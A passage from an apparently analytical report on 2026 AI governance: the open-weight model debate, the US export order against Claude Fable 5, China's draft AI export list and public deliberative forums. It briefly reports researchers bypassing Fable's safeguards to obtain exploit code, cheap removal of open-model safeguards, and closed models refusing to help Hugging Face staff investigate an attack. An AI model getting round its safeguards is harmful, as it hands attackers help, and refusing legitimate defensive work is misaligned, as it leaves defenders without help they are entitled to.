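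OpenAI's signature is harder to explain, since it mostly sells access to closed models. Forlini suggests that the company wanted to discourage the government from dictating which models companies may offer. OpenAI had recently been required to work closely with officials before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol. But the New York Times reported that OpenAI, like Anthropic, had pressed for restrictions on Chinese competitors. The letter took no position on such restrictions, so OpenAI could sign it and press for them without contradicting itself.

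There were also fewer separate interests than names. The American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups, had launched in partnership with Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, and all three were among the first 25 names. All of those 25 except the Linux Foundation and Mozilla were companies, investors or business groups.

### The start-ups' appeal

In the weeks after K3's launch, nearly 200 companies in the newly formed Little Tech Association wrote to Trump, Lutnick and Kratsios, including Y Combinator and Proton, the Swiss company that had made a deal with the Apertus team. According to HSToday's *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese Open Weight AI*, they wanted both "world-leading American open-weight models" and continued access to existing foreign ones, including Chinese models. They accepted targeted safeguards but opposed a broad ban.

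Suhail Doshi, founder of the start-up Particle, predicted that hundreds of companies would "instantly die" after a ban and that the rest would have to pay Anthropic. He was guessing and had a lot to lose, but many young companies had built products on Chinese weights. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* similarly argues that restrictions would push start-ups towards a few closed models whose owners set the prices.

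The appeal is some of the best evidence that using open weights can lead to influence over policy. These companies shared an interest because they had downloaded or rented the same few models, and they organised to defend it. A cheap closed model from China would also have had customers who opposed a ban, but probably fewer companies that had built it into their own products.

### Anthropic's reply

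Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reports that Anthropic was the only leading AI laboratory that declined to sign the industry letter. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a post the company published on 27 July that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous capabilities were "a public good".

Amodei's main worry was that an authoritarian government might build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for military superiority or to repress its own people. Whether the weights were public would make no difference to this danger, because the worst model might be one that a government trained in secret for its army. He also worried that people would use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models would have serious alignment problems. He thought open weights were potentially riskier than closed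 ones in these respects, because developers can hardly monitor or restrict them and cannot take them back. But banning American businesses from using them would not help, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate businesses.

He proposed three other measures:

- The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and act against smuggling. Chinese developers would then lack the computing power to overtake American ones.
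- It should crack down on industrial-scale distillation, which lets Chinese developers build better models than their chips would otherwise allow.
- Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should have to go through safety tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

Amodei agreed with the letter that open weights widen access, give customers more control and increase competition, at least for some uses. He also agreed that the law should deal with distillation through targeted measures. But he rejected the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that someone with a capable model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence such as a vaccine would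 take years to develop and distribute. He wanted tests to settle such questions.

This seems the more careful position on safety, because the answer may well differ between computer security and biology. But compulsory testing could restrict open models more than Amodei's opposition to a ban suggests. Anyone can remove the safeguards from published weights, so if testers remove them before testing, a strong open model could fail where an equally capable closed one passed. The same rule would apply to both, but it would still prevent the release of some open models. Supporters would reply that nobody should publish those models. The choice of tests and pass marks would therefore matter a great deal, and Amodei does not propose in his post who should make it.

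American law also could not make Moonshot test a model before publishing it in Beijing. Amodei acknowledged that testing would have to be global to work, and thought China might cooperate on biological weapons out of self-interest. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) suggests that the United States could instead allow a model onto its market only if it passed testing. If a published model failed, keeping it off the market would be much like the ban on business use that Amodei considered ineffective against attackers.

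### The accusation of self-interest

David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, wrote on 19 July that the leading closed laboratories wanted the government "to eliminate their open-source competition". OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, and cheap open models threatened their prices. An anonymous person close to the administration told Axios that leading laboratories or their allies, which the person did not name, had approached it every three to five months with an idea for banning open-source models.

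The New York Times reported that Anthropic had pressed for restrictions on Chinese competitors. The company declined to comment to the newspaper, and Amodei denied in his post only that it had ever sought a ban on open weights. The measures he supported on chips and distillation would also slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so the company could benefit without a ban. Some critics added that Anthropic was badly placed to complain about copying because it had paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books.

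However, Amodei had set out the same two worries in an essay six months earlier, before K3 existed, and compulsory testing would apply to Anthropic's own models. Anthropic was also not unusual in having a commercial interest. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry" that was mostly about money and market power. This seems a fair description of both camps, but it does not settle whose safety arguments are correct.

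### Hugging Face and the rules of use

The July attack on Hugging Face gave supporters of open weights a useful example, because the company's staff investigated it with GLM-5.2 after closed models refused to help. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the closed models' safety filters could not tell someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) identifies the closed models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. Running GLM-5.2 on its own machines also let the company avoid sending anyone else the stolen credentials in the evidence.

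The developers of the closed models decided which requests were acceptable, and customers had no way to get an exception quickly. Hugging Face made that decision itself when it used GLM-5.2. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that open models let the staff work "without asking anyone's permission".

This control over one's own copy, which Kapoor and colleagues described, was clearly valuable here. It also required skilled staff and powerful computers, which many victims of an attack would not have. An attacker with the same model could ignore the developer's rules just as easily.

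People drew different lessons from the case. Delangue, whose business depends on open models, said open source was the fastest way to give defenders what they need. Sacks argued that American developers should stop limiting their models on tasks that Chinese ones perform. Hugging Face was more cautious in its own statement, writing that the incident was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and that the company was passing its experience on to the developers concerned. A closed developer could respond by giving verified security teams more freedom. Hugging Face could ask for this change, but the developer would decide whether to make it.

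### What the government decided in August

At the start of August, the White House settled on a voluntary framework under which companies can submit closed models for government review before release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it should be read as restricting them after release. The White House did not plan to publish the framework.

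The administration therefore let developers decide whether to release open weights, as it had in 2025. It had also backed away from banning the use of Chinese models, at least for now, and turned to making American ones more competitive. But it had not ruled anything out. The Commerce Department was investigating whether Chinese companies had obtained restricted chips, and Axios called the question of Chinese open models "far from resolved".

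Not everyone had expected the administration to retreat. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, published on the day of the letter, Uren (2026) wrote that it seemed certain to put some Chinese companies on the Entity List. The New York Times attributed the retreat to the outcry from Silicon Valley. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta had coordinated their arguments in private messages, phone calls and video conferences.

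The lobbying probably made a difference, but officials had other reasons to hold back. They had rejected similar ideas in 2025 without any public campaign urging them to, and the president's plan supported open models. Chinese leader Xi Jinping was due to visit in September, and people in the industry did not expect harsh measures before then. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition. If he is right, the companies were partly telling officials what they already believed.

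The decision also had a drawback that the letter's signatories did not discuss. The framework lets officials review a closed model before its release, when they can still ask for changes. Developers can release an open model without this review, even though, unlike a closed model, it cannot be withdrawn afterward.

### Proposals in the autumn

Most of the later proposals aimed to strengthen American open models. The Business Software Alliance represents software companies that build products with both open and closed models. Its chief executive, Victoria Espinel (2026), had argued in August that governments should not choose between the two, because what mattered was whether organisations could keep choosing for themselves. She also asked governments to pay for shared defences, such as testing tools and reference datasets.

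The G20, a group of large economies, discussed open weights at its technology meeting on 1 September. Mark Zuckerberg argued against broad restrictions on them, and the American government urged others to avoid sweeping new rules, according to The Drop Times' *Open-Weight AI Puts Openness on the Policy Agenda* (2026).

The same day, a House subcommittee approved the Open-Source AI Leadership Act and sent it to the full Energy and Commerce Committee. Chilson (2026) had cited a draft in testimony to the House on 30 June, so the bill was not simply a response to K3. According to its sponsor's office (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, 2026), the bill would require the Commerce Department to find out what prevents people from adopting American open models and work with companies to remove those obstacles. The department would also have to assess leading models from foreign adversaries for security, censorship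 and misuse, and publish the results. The bill would not forbid anyone to release or use a model, but the published assessments might still help voters or small businesses that cannot test K3 themselves.

AI laboratories have asked for an exemption from competition law so that they can cooperate against security threats and distillation. In *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026), the Manhattan Institute, a New York think tank, suggests granting it only to laboratories that agree to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once each model has passed an independent risk evaluation. Developers could then plan around American releases, which now depend on each company's wishes.

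This bargain would give outsiders more say over release than any other 2026 proposal. Congress would set the terms, and an evaluator could stop a scheduled release. But a company could keep full control by declining the exemption, so the plan would work only if the laboratories wanted it badly enough.

### The House investigation

Two House committees had been investigating American companies' use of Chinese open models since April, and their report of 20 November makes the case for intervening (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). In the foreword, the two chairmen compare the models to equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. Another House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small American phone companies kept buying it because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen think AI models will be harder to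 remove, because a company can adapt and rename one and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

They also present evidence that the danger had grown since the joint evaluation of K3. In September an American developer reported that Z.AI's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The developer may have had a commercial interest in reporting this, but an American government agency also rated the model the most capable open-weight model at cyberattacks. The model was presumably GLM-5.3, whose staged release the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* gives as an example of good practice. According to the chairmen, anyone could remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars.

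That is a stronger argument for testing models before release than for stopping American companies from using them. The committees' recommendations include building an American alternative, tracking which models are in use, sharing information about threats and penalising illicit distillation. These measures would take effect only if Congress or the administration adopted them.

### Who spoke for the public

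The companies that run open models were heard in Washington in 2026, and the government's decision largely suited them. The people affected by those companies' choices had no comparable part in the decision. NTIA had invited public comment in 2024, but accounts of the discussions in July and August 2026 mention officials, executives, investors and start-up founders, and no public consultation. Because the White House kept its framework private, citizens could not read the text that exempted open models.

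Members of Congress were the only participants the public had chosen to represent it. The House subcommittee held hearings and voted on its bill. The two investigating committees held closed round tables with federal agencies, industry representatives and academics. They also questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the three companies had used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and stocktaking. DoorDash could explain why it wanted to choose its own models both in the July letter, which it had signed, and in its answers to the committees. Its customers and couriers could write to their representatives, as they could have done if every model were closed.

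## Governments that cut off access: Claude Fable 5 and China's draft export list

In June 2026 the White House forced a closed American model offline worldwide with a letter to one company. In August it let developers keep publishing open weights. In October China proposed export rules for its own AI that would treat open and closed models in almost the opposite way.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

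Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable was open to the general public and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it to defend computer systems.

Three days later, on a Friday evening, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter. From then on the company needed a licence to export either model or to give any foreign person access to it, including its own foreign employees. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, calls the step unprecedented. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's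 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. Its older models remained available.

The controls lasted 18 days. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick let named organisations use Mythos again on 26 June. He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and the public regained access to Fable the next day.

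### What the two sides said about the danger

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power. The researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Lutnick gave a broader reason in his letter. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that he feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models.

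David Sacks said the government had first asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. He thought the method could help someone get a cyberweapon working. Anthropic thought it had exposed only minor flaws that people already knew about. The company then gave the same tasks to other models, and every model it tried could write the same exploit code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. The order to Anthropic did not affect Kimi.

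Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. If the result is right, the order failed the marginal-risk test that NTIA had recommended in 2024, because attackers could get the same help elsewhere. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that officials had assessed the risks themselves. According to S&P Global (2026), he also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order, and he said the law did not require them to.

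### Whether using a model counts as an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the bureau tell a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that it now needs a licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two provisions that he cited. One concerns military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, although the order applied to foreigners from every country. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

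Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes three things that the government might have been trying to control:

- The weights. These are the easiest to treat as an export, because they are the technology itself. But they never leave Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would affect the company's foreign staff and hardly any users.
- Dangerous answers. The regulations cover information that someone needs to develop or use a controlled item. An answer that helped to build a cyberattack tool might qualify.
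- Access to the running model. This is the most doubtful, because export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners who use American software online. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that members thought existing law did not go that far.

Lutnick's letter covered access. Rozenshtein considers the legal framework at least plausible, but the Harvard essay is more sceptical. In 2016 the bureau explained that "potential access" to a technology does not release it, because the technology stays hidden. Someone who sends Fable a question gets an answer and never sees the weights. The government could reply that foreign laboratories use distillation to copy a model from its answers. However, people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, and the regulations still do not treat giving the program to a foreigner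 in the United States as an export. The company Legion Legaltech made some of these arguments in a lawsuit on 23 June, a week before Lutnick withdrew the order.

The regulations also exempt software that is already widely available. The essay suggests that Anthropic might have relied on this exemption, but it seems to fit published weights much better, since anyone can obtain them. If so, American export law is weakest against the models that are hardest to control in practice.

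### The terms on which Fable came back

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks suspicious ones. It stops the method in the Amazon report in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The company promised to give officials earlier access to its most powerful models, tell them quickly about serious ways around its safeguards, and supply computing power for government tests.

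Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire Not Peace Treaty*, another law firm's analysis, quotes Lutnick's warning that the department could bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The exact terms of those commitments are not public. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme for developers to show the government new models up to 30 days before release. When asked how officials could make the next company cooperate, Kessler said companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

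Officials gained real influence over how a private company releases its models and what those models refuse. Amazon also had some influence, because its researchers supplied the evidence. Users had no part in the talks, and the model they got back refuses more of their requests.

Members of Congress complained but did not decide anything. Six days after the order, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from the office of Rep. Liccardo, questioned the new use of export powers. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, objected that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a law with a transparent procedure. Such a law would give elected legislators a say in the rules, which they did not have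 in June.

The settlement also depended on the model being closed, because Anthropic could add a classifier to the only running version of Fable. It could not have done this if the weights had been published.

### China's draft list

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine. 谢 and 黄 (2026) report in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* that 14 of the 40 would be prohibited and 26 would need an export licence. 新华网's *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (2026) reproduces the official announcement, which invited comments until 15 November.

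The prohibited group includes AI that generates malicious code, and models that companies have trained on what Chinese law calls core data. A large model would be restricted if it met any one of three conditions, according to 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*:

- Its training took at least 10^26 operations. This is the figure in California's vetoed bill and ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk.
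- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the ten most capable models in the world.

Under the last condition, a company may not know during training whether its model will need a licence, because rankings change as competitors release new models.

The commerce ministry told reporters that what matters is whether restricted technology leaves China. 第一财经's *商务部：对于纳入限制类的人工智能技术开展海外本地化部署 属于技术出口管理范围* (2026) gives the full answer on foreign deployment. That answer and the announcement together produce the following rules.

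| What a Chinese developer does with a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Has already published the weights | Outside the rules |
| Publishes the weights of a new model | Needs a licence, which is automatic |
| Installs the model on its own cloud abroad | Needs a licence, which can be automatic |
| Installs the model on a foreign customer's machines | Needs a licence; no general promise of automatic approval |
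| Lets foreigners use it through an API, an app or a website | Not a technology export |
| Offers a lightweight version that runs on a user's device | Not a technology export |

The United States had treated a foreigner's query to a hosted model as an export. China's draft would control only transfers of the model itself, which is also how American regulators had traditionally understood exports, and would leave queries unrestricted. Under the draft, it would be simpler for a developer with a restricted model to release the weights publicly than to sell a private copy to one foreign bank.

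### How much control an automatic licence gives Beijing

Officials say developers could generally export AI technology they want to open-source as soon as they file an application. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) likewise reports that past open releases are exempt and future ones qualify for automatic licences. A prohibited technology presumably could not get a licence.

Unlike an exemption, an automatic licence still requires the developer to file before publishing, so the government would learn about each large release while it could still act. The ministries also say they will keep adjusting the list. If they became worried about open models, they could revise it again to end automatic approval for new ones, and the filing procedure would already be in place.

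The rules would change little for the best-known open models. 荣 lists Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 as having more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. K3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the open version of Qwen3.8-Max are already public, so the controls would not apply to them. ERNIE 5.0 would be covered because Baidu kept it closed. Baidu had published the weights of Ernie 4.5 a year earlier under competitive pressure, but that pressure evidently did not commit it to publishing the weights of every later model.

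The plan's registration requirement took effect immediately. Until the final list comes into force, companies must register any export of the 40 technologies in advance, stating the recipient, country, intended use and expected price. The requirement covers selling the technology, licensing it for use abroad and transferring control of its owner to a foreigner. Publishing weights is not listed separately, although an open licence lets people abroad use the technology.

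Manus, a company that developed an AI agent in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and then agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. Chinese regulators banned the purchase in April 2026, and Manus abandoned it in August. 荣 thinks the case pushed the government towards formal rules on foreign control. It also shows that a state can still control who owns a company after the staff have left the country.

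### Who was heard before the draft appeared

In 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the commerce ministry says it listened to major companies before publishing the draft and had research institutes and industry associations assess the plans. It does not name the companies or say what they asked for. The draft's lenient treatment of open source suits companies such as Alibaba and Moonshot, but they may not have had to ask for it, because the government was already encouraging open-source AI.

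Anyone could then comment by email, fax or letter on the technologies, the thresholds and the easier procedures. The process was more open than Washington's in June, when Anthropic received a confidential letter on a Friday evening and had to comply immediately. The month-long comment period doesn't prove that officials were willing to change anything, and they did not delay the registration rule to consider the comments.

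The Chinese government presents the changes as routine and directed at no particular country. In Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the trade professor Cui Fan defends them as a way to stop others from "cherry-picking" China's most advanced technology. That is a reasonable motive for controlling private sales, but it is hard to reconcile with automatically allowing the same technology to be given to everyone. The government probably expects to gain more from foreigners building on Chinese models than from keeping the models in China.

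### What a state can control after publication

Rozenshtein's three targets are harder to control once a model's weights are public. The weights have already crossed the border. People produce dangerous answers on their own machines, so no developer is involved who could apply for a licence. No single service gives everyone access, so a government can't end access by writing to one company.

The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, such as a shipment of numbered goods that inspectors can track. The Fable order is partly a counterexample, because it took effect worldwide before midnight. Anthropic could shut the model down through its servers, but it could not use them to tell foreigners from Americans. The argument is much stronger for published weights, since copies carry no serial numbers and are free to make.

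A government does keep some power over open models, mainly over the organisations that use and host them.

| Point of control | Model hosted by its developer | Model with published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | The state can ask for tests, or require a licence | The same, and this is the last chance to stop the release |
| The developer's service | Shutting it down removes the model everywhere | Shutting it down removes only one way to use the model |
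| Other hosts | They depend on the developer's permission | The state can order hosts in its own territory to stop |
| Businesses | They lose the model when the service ends | The state can ban its use or keep it out of public contracts |
| Chips | Restrictions can limit how many people the developer serves | Restrictions slow the next model and make large ones harder to host |

Pressure on hosts is most effective for a very large model such as Kimi K3, because few organisations can run it themselves. But a host in another country could keep offering the model, and its government might not want to stop it.

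Rules for businesses work on companies that obey the law and have something to lose. If inspectors check, these rules can keep a bank from secretly using a model for loan decisions. Like the ban on business use that Amodei rejected, they do little to stop attackers.

Chip controls take effect more slowly. They cannot disable a copy of a model on hardware someone already owns, but they can make it more expensive to run a large model for many people and to train a successor. Ownership rules are slower still. When China stopped Meta from buying Manus, it affected who would develop the company's later products but not who could use the existing one.

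The Fable dispute shows that a state may find it difficult to use the time before publication well. Anthropic says that it, the British and American governments and several outside organisations tested Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch, yet the Amazon report appeared within three days. Because the model was hosted, officials could act on the discovery and later reverse their decision. If a developer had published the weights on 9 June, the same discovery would have come too late for officials to cut off access. If Anthropic's later tests were correct, blocking the release as a precaution would have kept a useful model from everyone for very little benefit.

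### What people in other countries could do

Suppose a software company in Brazil had built a product on Fable by the evening of 12 June. It could switch to an older Claude model or a competitor's, but it could not keep Fable running at any price. It could ask the Brazilian government to complain. Axios reports that the loss weakened the cyber defences of American allies. Those allies presumably had better contacts in Washington than a small customer did, but neither they nor the company could vote out the officials responsible.

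The same company would be safer if it had downloaded Kimi K3, because neither Beijing nor Washington could delete its copy. If Moonshot closed its service, the company could rent K3 from another host, and an American ban on hosting would affect it only if that host were American. The Brazilian government could still prohibit the model, but Brazilians elect the politicians who would make that decision.

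The company's risk of losing access depends on how it uses a Chinese model. If it uses Moonshot's API, China's draft list doesn't restrict that, but Moonshot can cut it off, and Chinese regulators could later decide that remote access counts as an export, as American regulators did without warning. If it wants Baidu to install ERNIE 5.0 on the company's premises, it would have to wait for a licence from a Chinese ministry. Only a copy already on the company's own disks is beyond the reach of both governments.

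Like Ukraine with Gemma, though, the company would still depend on foreigners for the next model. It could get K3's successor only if Moonshot chose to publish the weights and the Chinese government kept approving such releases.

Open weights thus protect people from a foreign government's decision to cut them off, but do not give them a say in it. The Brazilian company could have emailed the Chinese ministry before 15 November, because the announcement invited public comments and did not exclude foreigners. But it could have done so whether it had downloaded K3, paid for ERNIE or never used a Chinese model.

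## Asking the public: deliberative forums, model constitutions and polls

The individuals who wrote to NTIA in 2024 were self-selected, and many of them worked with AI. Several AI companies have tried to hear from other people by picking a group that resembles the population and asking it how AI should behave. Researchers call this a deliberative forum if the group also hears evidence and discusses the question before answering.

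### How Meta recruits for its Community Forums

Meta piloted the method in 2022 on climate misinformation, then asked more than 6,000 people in 32 countries about bullying in virtual worlds. In June 2023 it announced a forum on generative AI. Meta's *Bringing People Together to Inform Decision-Making on Generative AI* (2023) puts the forums under the heading "An Open Approach to Developing New Technologies", so the company presented public consultation and openness as parts of one policy.

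*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes how Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran the event that October. Meta chose Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States for the event. The polling firm YouGov interviewed 16,344 people in those countries, and 5,476 were interested in taking part. The organisers invited 3,974 of them and put the other 1,502 in a control group, which would only fill in surveys. The event was attended by 1,545 people, or 9.4% of those interviewed.

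Participants rated 38 proposals about chatbots, spent a weekend discussing them, and rated them again. They met by video in small groups, where software managed the queue of speakers and prompted anyone who had stayed quiet. Each group also agreed on questions for a panel of experts. An advisory committee had checked the briefing materials.

Chang and colleagues weighted the answers to match each country's population and concluded that the results apply to that population. This seems too confident, because weighting can correct for too many graduates but not for too many people interested enough in AI to spend a weekend on it. The control group resembled the participants, but its members had also wanted to attend, so it cannot show how participants differed from the majority who declined.

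### How participants changed their minds

The share of American participants who agreed that a chatbot should draw on a user's past conversations even if the user did not know fell from 44% before the discussions to 34% afterwards. Support for using past conversations rose from 67% to 78% if users knew about it and could delete the history. *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (Broxmeyer, 2024) reports that opinion moved by as much as 20.5% on some questions.

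The discussions caused only part of this movement, because people in the control group changed their minds too. For instance, the Americans' average rating for using conversations secretly fell by 0.97 points among participants and by 0.37 in the control group, so only the difference of 0.60 points can be credited to the forum. Chang and colleagues made this comparison for 36 proposals in each country, 144 comparisons in total, and found 30 statistically significant differences. Chance alone would produce about seven, so deliberation had a real effect, but on a minority of the questions.

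### What Meta did with the answers

Meta has held four forums on AI since 2023.

| Forum | Participants | Subject | What Meta reports doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 1,545 in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US | Principles for chatbots | Added notices about data use, set its approach to chatbot memory, chose a more neutral default style |
| October 2024 | 887 in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey | How personal and proactive AI agents should be | No specific change |
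| November 2025, with five other companies | 503 in India and the US | How people should use AI agents | No specific change |
| November 2025 | About 550 in India and the US | Privacy and rules for AI glasses | Briefed its product teams |

The account of what changed after the first forum comes from Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, which credits participants with helping to shape "some of the most foundational choices" in its products. That claim is plausible but hard to check. Meta sells personalised services, so it probably wanted its chatbots to remember conversations anyway, and participants agreed to this on condition that users were told. The evidence of influence would be stronger if participants had rejected something Meta wanted and Meta had given it up.

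The earlier forum on virtual worlds had a more specific result. Meta says that forum contributed directly to its decision to offer "mute assist", which detects speech automatically in public spaces. After the 2024 forum, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab promised in *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* that Meta would disclose more about how it used the results, and that the Lab would call past participants to tell them. But Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI*, updated in March 2026, lists what participants wanted without naming a product that changed.

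Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft joined Meta for the industry-wide forum in 2025. Civil society groups, including the Center for Democracy & Technology, vetted the briefing materials. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that participants were happy for AI agents to do low-risk tasks but wanted safeguards, such as a final say before an agent did anything medical or financial. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* quotes Cohere's chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, who said the results "underscore the importance of our key focus areas". Companies will readily welcome results like these, which support what they are already doing. The Lab planned another round for 2026 with more companies.

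Meta looks for topics for its forums that are significant, pose a real dilemma, and affect more than one product. Whether to publish a model's weights meets all three conditions. Participants could influence how a chatbot behaves, but as of June 2026 Meta listed no forum about releasing models, although it had switched from open to closed release two months earlier.

### Who should set the rules for AI glasses

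The 2025 forum on wearable devices did ask who should decide, but only about the use of AI glasses, which Meta sells. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports the answers of 319 Americans, who rated each option separately and so could support several. These are the figures for public places.

| Who should decide | Support before | Support after | No opinion before | No opinion after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
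| People themselves, "based on social norms and expectations" | 59.2% | 67.9% | 10.7% | 1.7% |
| Governments | 31.6% | 38.9% | 10.6% | 3.2% |
| Companies | 22.7% | 23.9% | 9.9% | 2.2% |
| The AI assistant in the glasses | 21.5% | 19.6% | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Nobody (there should be no rules) | 35.8% | 24.3% | 8.3% | 0.4% |

The "before" column is in effect a small opinion poll, with a margin of error of at least five percentage points. Support for individual choice rose by 8.7 points while the share with no opinion fell by 9.0. Support for governments rose by 7.3 points while the share with no opinion fell by 7.4. The average rating barely changed in either case, so the forum seems mostly to have helped undecided people form a view. The exception was having no rules, where opposition rose from 48% to 65%.

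The wording may also have made the most popular answer, individual choice, more appealing. Only that option mentioned "social norms and expectations", which makes it sound considerate. The options for governments and companies had no similar qualification, such as respect for privacy. Most participants wanted people to decide for themselves but also opposed having no rules, which suggests that many understood individual choice to include some limits.

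The Americans had more trust in institutions that were already in charge. After the discussions, 80% wanted workplaces and schools to set the rules on their own premises. Participants in India slightly preferred that governments decide about public places, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Deliberative Democracy Lab Releases Findings on Public Attitudes Toward AI Wearables*. A company selling the same glasses in both countries could not satisfy both groups with one policy.

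About a tenth of the Americans began with no opinion on who should decide about camera glasses, while 30% of respondents to the 2023 poll on open-sourcing powerful models said they did not know. The difference may be because most people can picture a stranger wearing a camera, but fewer have reason to think about model weights.

### How about 1,000 Americans wrote rules for a chatbot

Anthropic trains its Claude models to follow a written list of principles, which it calls a constitution. In 2023 it tried letting the public write one, in partnership with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that looks for ways to give society a say in AI development. The organisation explains in *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* that Anthropic's method appealed to it because written principles steer a model's behaviour directly.

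For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. They could not match by race because the survey company did not track it. They also excluded people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, after a trial without this filter produced poor data.

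Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements as examples, and each person had to vote on 30 before writing a new one. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and irrelevant statements, which left 275. They counted "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because the model had no way to report anything.

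To choose among the 275, the software first sorted the voters into two groups according to how they had voted. It estimated the share of each group that would agree with a statement and multiplied the two shares. If 95% of one group and 80% of the other agreed, the score would be

0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76.

The researchers kept statements that scored at least 0.723, so this one would pass. A statement with 99% support in one group and 60% in the other would score 0.59 and fail, even if the first group contained four-fifths of the participants and 91% of all participants therefore agreed with it. The rule protects a minority from being outvoted, but it gives the minority something close to a veto and tends to keep divisive subjects out of the constitution.

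The researchers chose 0.723 for ease of comparison, not on principle, because it gave the public constitution 95 separate ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own. Then they merged similar statements and rewrote them as instructions. "AI should be respectful", for example, became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

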